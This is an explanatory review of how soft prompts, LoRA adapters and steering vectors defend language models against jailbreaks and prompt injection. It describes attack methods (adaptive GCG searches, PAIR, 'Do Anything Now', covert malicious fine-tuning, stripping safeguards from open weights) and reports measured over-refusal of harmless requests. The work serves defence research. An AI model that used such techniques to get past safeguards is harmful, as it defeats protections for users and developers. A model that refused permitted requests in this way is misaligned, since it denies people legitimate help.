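# The robustness of parameter-efficient safety methods against adversarial users

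## The methods, the attackers and the measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities from huge collections of text. Their developers then train them further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. This safety training is imperfect, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

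Developers can try to make a model safer through full fine-tuning, which is further training that may change every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) instead trains a small number of added or selected parameters and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Soft prompts and adapters are both PEFT methods. Activation steering is a related method that changes the model's internal computation while it runs, often without conventional training.

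Parameter-efficient safety methods have advantages besides low cost. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used adapters because full fine-tuning for safety tends to damage a model's reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, wanted a safeguard that a developer could switch on for risky tasks and leave off for the rest. A safeguard that changes little of the model and is easy to remove suits an honest developer, but an attacker might also find it easy to override or discard. Whether this is so depends a good deal on the kind of attacker.

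### Where each method acts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called its input embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which updates each vector using the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. Both blocks work mainly by multiplying vectors by large matrices, whose entries make up most of the model's weights. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats.

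A model's weights stay the same for all users and requests until somebody retrains it. Activations are the intermediate vectors that the model's layers compute for each text, so they differ from request to request.

A soft prompt acts on the input. It is a short sequence of learned input vectors, not tied to real words, placed before the user's text. Chen and colleagues start with five random vectors *t*, put them in front of the embedded input *x*, and adjust them by gradient descent to lower the loss

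$$L_t(x,y) = -\log p_{\theta,t}(y \mid [t;x]),$$

where *y* is the answer they want and θ stands for the model's weights, which do not move. The layers process the five vectors as they would process five odd words, and later positions draw on them through attention. If the developer leaves the vectors out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Adapters act on the weights. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, kept separate or merged into it. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new matrix is

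$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a scaling constant that the developer picks. Training adjusts *A* and *B* but leaves *W* unchanged. The rank *r* is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. For an input vector *x*, the update adds α·*B*(*Ax*) to the output. Since *Ax* is one number, the update always moves the output along the same line, by an amount that depends on how well *x* matches *A*.

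Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the weight changes. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared a fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model with its original, the changes in most layers had a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions in which the change is large) of about 40 to 100.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing the input or the weights. It usually adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, at a chosen layer. Researchers often compute this vector by averaging the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. A refusal direction is a direction in the activations that strongly affects whether the model refuses a request, so it is an obvious candidate for steering by defenders and, as later experiments show, by attackers.

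Steering and rank-1 LoRA are similar in that both push activations along a fixed line. *A* makes the LoRA update depend on the input, whereas a plain steering vector pushes just as hard on a question about baking as on one about explosives. Steering is therefore likely to cause over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) unless the developer adds a condition for when to apply it.

Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters, a hidden size of 4,096 (the length of each embedding), 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 14,336. In each layer, a matrix called the up-projection widens the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. A rank-1 LoRA update to this matrix needs 14,336 numbers for *B* and 4,096 for *A*, which adds up to 18,432 per layer and 589,824 over all 32 layers.

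| Method | Where it acts | Numbers involved | Relative to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | Activations | 4,096 | about 1 in 2 million |
| Soft prompt of five vectors | Input | 20,480 | about 1 in 390,000 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every up-projection | Weights | 589,824 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | about 8 billion | all |

The number of trained parameters shows how much freedom the training had and how much a developer has to store, ship or delete. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a rank-1 update, once merged, can alter all 58.7 million entries of an up-projection, though only in one fixed pattern. It is also a poor guide to the compute that training needs, because tuning even five vectors means computing gradients through the whole model.

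### Four levels of access

The least equipped attacker is an ordinary chat user, who types text and reads the reply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests against a narrow version of this attacker, who sends a single prompt, cannot see the weights or the developer's hidden instructions, and uses only jailbreak techniques already in circulation. Real users can also retry and continue the conversation.

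A chat user who knows how the defense works can still only enter prompts, but has a large advantage over one who doesn't. Security engineers normally assume such an attacker, because they do not want a system's safety to depend on its design staying secret. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) do the same in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They also assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they do not consider a day's work for a cluster of graphics processors a real barrier. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the exact values of their five vectors but cannot change them. If such an attacker also has a copy of the model's weights, they can search offline for text that gets past the defense and then enter it as an ordinary prompt. Text found on one model sometimes works on another, though Maple and colleagues note that it often transfers badly.

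Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads training examples, the provider runs the training, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the security of hosted models, points out that this access allows an attacker to change the model itself. Such an attack may defeat a safeguard that would withstand any prompt. The provider can screen the uploaded data, but researchers have demonstrated covert malicious fine-tuning, in which the harmful examples are encoded so that they pass the screening.

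An attacker who holds the model's weights has the most power. Anyone can do so with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. This attacker can compute gradients, edit activations and fine-tune on data that no one screens. They can also run the model without its soft prompt, separate adapter or steering code. Testing whether an optional safeguard holds therefore reveals little about this attacker's chances, since they can remove it. It is more useful to measure how much effort the removal takes and whether any safe behaviour remains afterwards.

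### Malicious users and malicious data

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party hides instructions in data that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Researchers often call this indirect injection to distinguish it from direct injection, in which a user's own text overrides the developer's instructions.

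*SoK* (2026), which introduces a catalogue of injection attacks called PIAtlas, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works. Text that makes a company's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the recommendation breaks only the company's rules and isn't something the model's safety training forbids. A user can also jailbreak a model that has no developer instructions to override, by talking it into producing forbidden content. Protection against one attack may not protect against the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that an agent secure against jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection.

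Evidence on prompt injection is still relevant to attacks by malicious users, and some of the most careful work on soft prompts concerns injection. The mechanics are similar: in both cases, a few trained parameters have to outweigh adversarial text in an otherwise unchanged model, and attackers use many of the same search algorithms. Nasr and colleagues treat the two as instances of one problem and break defenses of both kinds with the same families of attack.

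But the defender's task differs, because the inputs in the experiments of Chen and colleagues have marked slots, one for the trusted instruction and one for untrusted data, so training can teach the model not to obey anything in the data slot. That rule doesn't help against a malicious user, whose words arrive in the slot that the model is supposed to obey, so the safeguard has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their content. Success is also easier to score for injection. One of their tests counts an attack as successful if the reply begins with the word "hacked", which requires no judgment about harm. If a method fails against injection, there is therefore good reason to doubt that it would stop jailbreaks, but a method that succeeds may do so because of the marked slots.

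### Counting successful attacks

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behavior, so a lower rate is safer. To measure it, a tester applies an attack to each harmful request on a list, and a judge (a person or a program) marks each answer as a success or a failure.

Researchers measure attack success in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the average over repeated tries; a stricter test for the defender, in which a request counts as broken if any of *N* tries succeeds; and a version that pools several attacks. The choice of measure can affect the result more than anything else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. GCG, or greedy coordinate gradient,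 is an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to choose adversarial text. GCG got one answer per request, while the new attack got 392. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, without a jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers highly random. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. Some of the requests were in fact harmless (one asked for tips on dating apps), so the figure overstates the danger. Even so, a safeguard that holds 99 times in 100 gives little protection against a user who keeps repeating a request.

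An ASR also needs a baseline. Maple and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on the same requests in plain form and under attack, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies with experiments of its own, found that Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to only 24.8% on average after 16 kinds of attack had rewritten them. In matched cases from these experiments, models that answered a harmful question directly could not make sense of the coded or scrambled version. Much of the research on small safeguards uses models of about this size, so the same caution applies to it.

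A low ASR is also of little value if the model is no longer useful. In tests by Hong and colleagues, one crude output filter cut average ASR from 26.5% to 2.7% on models reached through a public interface, but it also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points.

### Errors by automated judges

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most studies use automated judges. The early ones searched for stock refusal phrases, and they misfire often: an answer can open with an apology and go on to give the forbidden instructions. Most newer judges are language models themselves. Suppose that a judge catches a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is

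$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the judge catches 76% of true cases and falsely flags 16% of the others, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and falsely flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A defense can easily produce such a gap, since it may change the style of a model's answers as well as their content.

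*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) fell to last place after a correction for false alarms. The human labelers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result understates how accurate judges are in general. It still matters for ASR, which counts only flagged answers.

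The judge's prompt also affects the results. Hong and colleagues had the same judge score saved answers from one attack twice. It marked 3% to 18% of answers as harmful, depending on the version of the attack, when given the original harmful request with each answer, and 83% to 94% when given the full attack text instead. Small differences in ASR between papers that use different automated judges therefore deserve little trust. Human reviewers can be more reliable, at least when the standard is clear. In a study by Maple and colleagues, nine reviewers of 40 answers reached a reliability of 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, where 1 is full agreement.

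### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test evaluates a defense on a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack is optimized against the particular defense being tested. The attacker proposes a text, runs it against the defended model, scores the outcome, revises the text and repeats the process.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses in this way. Original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported ASRs near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defenses that add wording or markers to the prompt to prevent injection, ASR rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, which removes much of the doubt about judges. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*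 (2026) reports a smaller but still large gap for injection defenses on Qwen3-4B. The strongest static attack on each defense had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack.

A test is adaptive only if someone adjusts the attack to the defense, however powerful the algorithm is. Standard GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix, but without that adjustment the result may still be poor evidence about a determined attacker. A high ASR on a static test is enough to show that a defense is weak, but a low one shows only that old attacks no longer work. Even a failed adaptive attack shows only that particular people with a particular budget did not get through. On a subset of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants in a public competition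 collectively succeeded in all of them.

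## Soft prompts as safety instructions

Developers often put a written instruction to refuse dangerous requests before the user's text. How well this works depends on the model and the wording. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the instruction that Meta published with Llama 2 on eight models of about 7 billion parameters in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. It cut the models' compliance with harmful requests from 49.4% to 10.3% on average, but one model still complied with 62% of them. It also raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions from 1% to 19%. A soft prompt replaces the instruction's words with numbers, so that training can search for a better instruction than a person would write.

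### How prompt tuning works

Prompt tuning is the usual way to make a soft prompt. The developer chooses the number of vectors and their starting values, which can be random or the embeddings of a written instruction. The developer then collects training examples that pair inputs with the answers the model should give. Gradient descent adjusts only the vectors to lower a loss, usually the negative log-probability of the desired answers. After training, the developer places the vectors before each new request.

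The training examples matter as much as the method. If every example paired a harmful request with a refusal, the model could lower the loss most easily by refusing everything. Developers therefore usually add harmless requests with normal answers or penalize needless refusals in some other way.

Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Soft Begging*, an early proposal without experiments, that soft prompts would always be more effective than control through text. One argument for this is that training can give a soft prompt any values, whereas a user who types can only choose from a fixed vocabulary. But the developer has to settle on one soft prompt in advance, and an attacker can then tailor a different text to each request.

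### Learned vectors and real tokens

Three methods from 2024 set the pattern for later work. Directed representation optimization (DRO), by Zheng and colleagues, tunes continuous vectors. The team had found that models already separate harmful from harmless questions internally, without any safety instruction. Adding an instruction moves both kinds of question towards refusal, which explains the extra refusals of harmless ones. DRO therefore starts from the embeddings of a written instruction and trains them to move the two kinds apart. It fits a refusal score *f* to the model's activations at the last input token, and for a harmful question it minimizes

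$$-\log \sigma\big(f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)\big),$$

where $x_\theta$ is the activation with the trained vectors, $x_0$ is the activation with the original instruction, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a harmless question the sign of the difference flips. A further term penalizes changes in the activations that have nothing to do with refusal.

With 200 training questions, DRO reduced average compliance on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, from 10.3% to 1.4%. Ordinary prompt tuning on the same questions reduced it only to 6.8%. DRO also reduced refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%, and the success rate of GCG attacks from 13.3% to 3.1%. The GCG test was static, because the team optimized the attack text on Llama 2 and reused it on every model. The trained vectors stayed very close to their starting points. In 18 of 24 cases, the nearest real words were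 exactly those in the original instruction.

The other two methods search for real tokens. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces robust prompt optimization (RPO), which produces a 20-token suffix. The algorithm applies several jailbreaks to each training request and keeps the one most likely to succeed against the current suffix. It then swaps tokens in the suffix, much as GCG does, to make a refusal more likely, and periodically reselects the strongest jailbreak. A suffix computed on Llama 2 7B cut the ASR on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR was used in training. Across six attacks from another benchmark, HarmBench, four of which were not used in training, the average ASR on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

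*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), which finds a 15-token prefix by alternating between improving an attack string and improving the prefix. A second loss term rewards normal answers to harmless questions. On Vicuna 7B, a model with little safety training, PAT cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%, while a handwritten reminder made no difference. On Llama 2 7B, which has had much more safety training, the reminder did almost as well as PAT (1.4% against 0.8%).

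Those attackers did not know the prefix. When Mo and colleagues gave them the prefix and the model's weights, GCG's success rate on Vicuna rose from 1% to 23%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which also generates attack text automatically, rose from 5% to 37%. Both rates were still well below the 92% and 72% for the undefended model.

Real tokens have a practical advantage, since a developer can paste them into any text interface, including that of a closed model such as GPT-4. Continuous vectors require access to the model's input embeddings and suit only the model that produced them. In return, they give training far more freedom. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, measured what this freedom is worth by optimizing the same loss in both forms on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Their loss uses a number λ that indicates how strongly the instruction affects the activation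 just before the answer begins, with 1 meaning roughly no effect:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\lambda^2\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^2)^2\big].$$

A larger ρ leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests but makes the model somewhat less safe. With a plain written instruction, the model answered 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. The best soft prompt lowered these rates by 3.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and the best real-token suffix by 2.8 and 3.6. Since the error margins were about 1.5 to 3 points, the experiment does not show that learned vectors work better than real tokens. Learned vectors added after the written instruction gave the largest fall in harmful answers, 4.7 points, but slightly more over-refusal.

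Dherin and colleagues also reran DRO. Its improvements were often larger than those of their own soft prompts, but less dependable. On new requests, 88 of 137 promising DRO versions still beat the written instruction, compared with 10 of 11 for their method. No form of the instruction carried over equally well to other benchmarks. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, so the results apply only to ordinary harmful requests.

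In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train two soft prompts for one model, one to encourage safe answers and the other to bring out harmful ones. They use the contrast between the two prompts to choose each token of the reply.

### DefensiveToken

DefensiveToken, a five-vector defense against prompt injection by Chen and colleagues, has the most informative tests of any soft prompt. They trained the vectors with the ordinary prompt-tuning loss on 51,000 instructions, half of them unchanged and half with an injected instruction in the data slot. The target answer is always the undefended model's response to the clean input, so training the vectors teaches the model to ignore injections without changing its style. One pass through the data took an hour on four A100 graphics processors.

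The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the soft prompt with written reminders and with fine-tuned defenses. StruQ fine-tunes the model on the same kind of examples, while SecAlign trains it to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to the injected one. The table averages the results for the four models. The written reminder repeats the user's task after the untrusted data.

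| Test | No defense | Written reminder | DefensiveToken | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, full | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker, ASR | 27.0% | 11.0% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| SEP, ASR | 79.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, ASR | 74.6% | 68.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.6% |
| CyberSecEval2, ASR | 40.5% | 39.6% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 26.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
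| AlpacaFarm with GCG, ASR | 95.2% | 99.8% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 28.8% | 37.4% |
| Usefulness (win rate) | 29.8% | 29.9% | 29.7% | 29.6% | 28.1% | 28.7% |

The first five rows use fixed injections. On TaskTracker, the largest of these tests with 31,000 cases, five vectors do as well as fine-tuning. They also match or beat both LoRA defenses on SEP and CyberSecEval2, although CyberSecEval2 has only 55 cases. The soft prompt compares less well on InjecAgent, in which the model calls software tools. This is mainly because of Qwen2.5 7B, where the soft prompt let through 15.8% of attacks and full fine-tuning let through 0.5%. The win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the answers to GPT-4's, hardly changes. Written reminders are much weaker throughout.

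Against GCG, which in this test takes the five vectors into account, the soft prompt does considerably worse. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model (ASR under GCG) | No defense | DefensiveToken | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, full | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
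| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

Chen and colleagues call their method "slightly weaker" than fine-tuning against such attacks. That understates the gap on Llama 3 8B, where GCG succeeded about thirteen times as often against the soft prompt as against full fine-tuning. The LoRA defenses are also clearly stronger than the soft prompt on both Llama models, but the soft prompt beats both kinds of LoRA on Falcon3. Full fine-tuning beats the soft prompt on all four models, but it also lowered Falcon3's win rate from 30.7% to 25.3%. None of the defenses protects Falcon3 or Qwen2.5 well, since GCG still succeeds at least 46% of the time.

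Typed text overrode the learned vectors in about half of the cases, even though the vectors could take any values. This is evidence against the conjecture that learned vectors will always outweigh text. The vectors still helped much more than a written reminder, which did nothing to stop GCG.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of vectors. On the two Llama models, a single vector brought the ASR of fixed AlpacaFarm injections below 1%. Falcon3 needed more. Its ASR was 84.6% with no vectors, 70.2% with one, 4.8% with five and 0.5% with twenty. Using twenty vectors lowered its win rate by 2.4 points, so the team chose five. Because these trials used fixed injections, they do not show whether twenty vectors would also resist GCG better than five.

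The position of the vectors in the input matters a great deal. With five vectors at the start, Llama 3.1 8B kept a win rate of 28.5%. With five at the end, no injection succeeded, but the win rate fell to 5.1%. This is probably because a transformer processes text from left to right, so vectors at the start can influence how the model processes the whole request, while vectors at the end can influence only the answer. Here they seem to have changed the answers indiscriminately.

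Training was also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far the vectors move at each step. At a tenth of the chosen rate, a single vector gave no protection. Five training runs with the chosen settings gave fairly consistent ASRs on SEP, between 1.5% and 4.2%.

The starting values also mattered. With twenty vectors, starting from a written instruction stopped all the fixed injections but gave a win rate of 25.7%, compared with 29.0% from a random start. The trained vectors are much larger than those of ordinary tokens. The absolute values of a vector's 4,096 numbers sum to about 34 for an average vocabulary token and about 4,330 for a DefensiveToken. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that ordinary tokens could hardly do the same job. However, the sum for a random starting vector is already about 3,270, so most of the difference comes from the starting point. DRO's vectors, which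 began as words, improved safety while staying close to them.

Some results also suggest that a soft prompt can learn less than an adapter. When the team trained five vectors on SecAlign's harder objective, the win rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 26.8%, and with twenty vectors it fell to 19.6%. A LoRA adapter learned the same objective and kept a win rate of 27.5%. SecAlign with LoRA was also the best defense against GCG on both Llama models, so this limitation may partly explain why the soft prompt is weak against GCG.

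Chen and colleagues state that DefensiveToken does not apply to jailbreaks or other attacks by malicious users.

### Copying a guard model into a soft prompt

TV-DiSP, a method from the chip company Qualcomm, addresses harmful requests by users. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) start from a common setup in which a separate guard model classifies every reply as safe or unsafe. If the guard rejects a reply, the user gets a stock refusal. Running two models takes a lot of memory and computation for a phone, so the team trains 100 soft-prompt vectors to make a single model behave like the pair. Training a model to imitate another system is called distillation.

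For each training request *x*, the base model writes an answer *y*, and the guard estimates the probability α that the answer is safe. The guarded system would return *y* with probability α and the stock refusal *y*ᵣ with probability 1 − α. Let *q* be the probability that the model with soft prompt *W* assigns to a response. Training minimizes

$$-\alpha\,\min\!\Big(0,\log\frac{q(y\mid x,W)}{\alpha}\Big)-(1-\alpha)\,\min\!\Big(0,\log\frac{q(y_r\mid x,W)}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

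The first term preserves the model's answer when the guard rates it safe, and the second makes a refusal more likely when the guard does not. Each term stops having an effect once the response is as probable as it would be in the guarded system. No one needs to label the requests, because training uses the guard's ratings instead.

The name refers to total variation, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Alfarra and colleagues prove that for any score φ between −1 and 1, such as a verdict on whether a response is safe,

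$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\varphi(r)]\big|\le 2\,D_{TV}(p,q),$$

where *p* is the guarded system, *q* the model with the soft prompt and *r* the response. If the distance were 0.05, for example, the average scores of the two could differ by at most 0.1.

The theorem is correct, but it offers little assurance about a trained soft prompt. The distance itself is hard to compute, so training works with an upper bound on it:

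$$D_{TV}\le 1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\Big(\frac{q(r\mid x,W)}{p(r\mid x,y)},1\Big)\Big].$$

This bound can be very loose. Suppose the base model has 100 equally likely answers to a question, all certainly safe. A perfect copy gives each answer a probability of 1%, so the true distance is 0, but the bound is 0.99. Real models have far more possible answers. Training also lowers an average over ordinary requests, whereas an attacker looks for a request on which the copy fails.

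The experiments used four small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a phone. The team trained each soft prompt in one pass over 10,000 requests, with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, as the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter version scored the results. The main test was the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, apparently without the benchmark's jailbreak attacks. Attaching a guard raised the share of safe responses from Llama 3 1B from 71% to 99%. TV-DiSP recovered much of this benefit and raised the safety of the 3-billion-parameter Llama and of Gemma 2 2B by about 20%.

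The gains on jailbreaks were smaller. On 500 fixed jailbreak prompts, the share of safe responses rose by just over five percentage points. The gain was much larger in a separate test with the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, where the share rose from 37% to 77%, though nearly a quarter of the attacks still worked. The undefended model was much weaker against that attack, which left more room to improve. The appendix on adversarial attacks contains no adaptive test. According to the same appendix, a sufficiently strong attacker with access to the model's weights could probably defeat the soft prompt.

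The soft prompt made the model somewhat less useful. On the phone, the model followed 65.4% of the instructions in IFEval, a test of instruction-following, down from 68.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. The model refused 36.1% of 2,000 safe requests, compared with 27.25% without the soft prompt. The guarded system refused 35.9%, so the soft prompt reproduced the guard's excess caution as well as its safety.

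A variant trained with KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, scored similarly on safety but refused 84.6% of the safe requests. Its high safety score is therefore weak evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training the soft prompt by reinforcement learning, with the guard's approval as the reward, brought Llama 3 1B to only 75% on HarmBench. The same model scored 71% without a prefix and just under 50% with 100 untrained random vectors in front of the input, so a prefix can also weaken refusals.

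The savings in computation vary with model size. The table shows the number of arithmetic operations per generated token, in billions, with a context of 512 tokens.

| Model | Alone | With TV-DiSP | With a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 2.15 | 2.35 (+9%) | 4.60 (+114%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.84 | 3.10 (+9%) | 5.28 (+86%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.55 | 5.00 (+10%) | 7.00 (+54%) |
| Llama 3 3B | 6.24 | 6.80 (+9%) | 8.68 (+39%) |

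The soft prompt also adds less than 1% to memory use, compared with 30% to 100% for the guard. Alfarra and colleagues describe the guarded system as needing twice the resources of the model alone, which is true of computation for the smallest model but not for the largest. The computation needed to read the soft prompt's 100 vectors is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as conversations get longer.

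### Do soft prompts beat LoRA?

Alfarra and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are the best choice for safety on small devices. They compared soft prompts with LoRA adapters and steering vectors trained with the same objective at seven learning rates. Soft prompts had the highest safety score at every rate, sometimes beating LoRA by more than 20 percentage points. Steering made the 1-billion-parameter Llama slightly safer and the 3-billion-parameter one less safe.

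This comparison favors soft prompts in several ways. The team limited the LoRA adapters to a rank of 2 or 3 so that they would have no more trainable parameters than 100 soft-prompt vectors, but developers rarely face such a limit. A rank-64 adapter on the query and value matrices (two of the matrices in each attention block) of the 3-billion-parameter Llama would take up about 37 megabytes, compared with roughly 1.6 gigabytes for the compressed model. The steering method used only one vector at one layer, or about a hundredth of the soft prompt's parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about how well steering would work with more.

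Training may also have stopped too early for LoRA. The team justified a single pass through the data by showing that the loss levels off after about 200 steps, but those curves are for soft prompts of different sizes, not LoRA. The seven learning rates, from 0.0006 to 0.003, might not suit LoRA either. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters at 0.00016, though these had a much higher rank.

The teacher and the judge also both belong to the Llama Guard family, so a soft prompt that learns the teacher's mistakes could score well with a judge that makes similar ones. To check this, Alfarra and colleagues rescored the HarmBench responses with Granite Guardian, a guard model from a different family. The soft prompt still helped, but Granite Guardian already rated most of the undefended models' responses safe, so the share of safe responses rose only from 92.25% to 98.25% on the smaller Llama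 and from 95.75% to 98.5% on the larger one. The check covered only the soft prompts, so the evidence that they outperform LoRA comes entirely from Llama Guard.

The DefensiveToken study compared the methods under very different conditions. Its LoRA adapters had rank 64 and changed 0.34% of the model's weights. On Llama 3 8B, that is about 27 million trained parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the soft prompt had. The models were also larger, and the task was to ignore text in a marked slot, which may be easier to learn with a few vectors than a guard model's judgments about harm.

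The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On fixed attacks, Chen and colleagues also found soft prompts about as good as LoRA, even though LoRA had far more parameters. LoRA's advantage appeared mainly when an attacker optimized against the defense, which Alfarra and colleagues did not test. A fairer comparison would train both methods from the same guard, give each the size and learning rate that suit it, and attack both adaptively. The GCG results suggest that LoRA would do better on Llama models, but the result reversed on Falcon3, so the outcome on other models is hard to predict.

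## LoRA adapters trained to refuse, compared with full fine-tuning

Developers who want an adapter to guard against malicious users as well as injected text usually use refusal training, which trains the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, every training step makes the safe answer more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses an unsafe answer to each request and trains the model to favor the safe one. For a request *x* with safe answer *s* and unsafe answer *u*, it minimizes

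$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(u\mid x)}{\pi_0(u\mid x)}\Big),$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original and β is a constant. The loss depends only on how far the safe answer has gained on the unsafe one, so once the gap is wide the weights hardly move. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of the safe answers. Either method can train a LoRA adapter or all the weights.

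### Protection against unseen jailbreaks

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their safety data was about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, each with a safe answer from GPT-4 and an unsafe answer. They trained the adapters on this data alone. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 ordinary examples, the usual way to protect a model's general abilities.

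The team then tested the models on other collections of jailbreaks, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on two of these collections, along with its scores on MATH-500 (competition mathematics, out of 100) and MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10).

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak, ASR | SG-Bench, ASR | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
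| None | 40.05% | 36.63% | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Supervised, LoRA, safety data | 7.80% | 0.85% | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Supervised, full, safety data | 0.05% | 0.08% | 60.4 | 6.64 |
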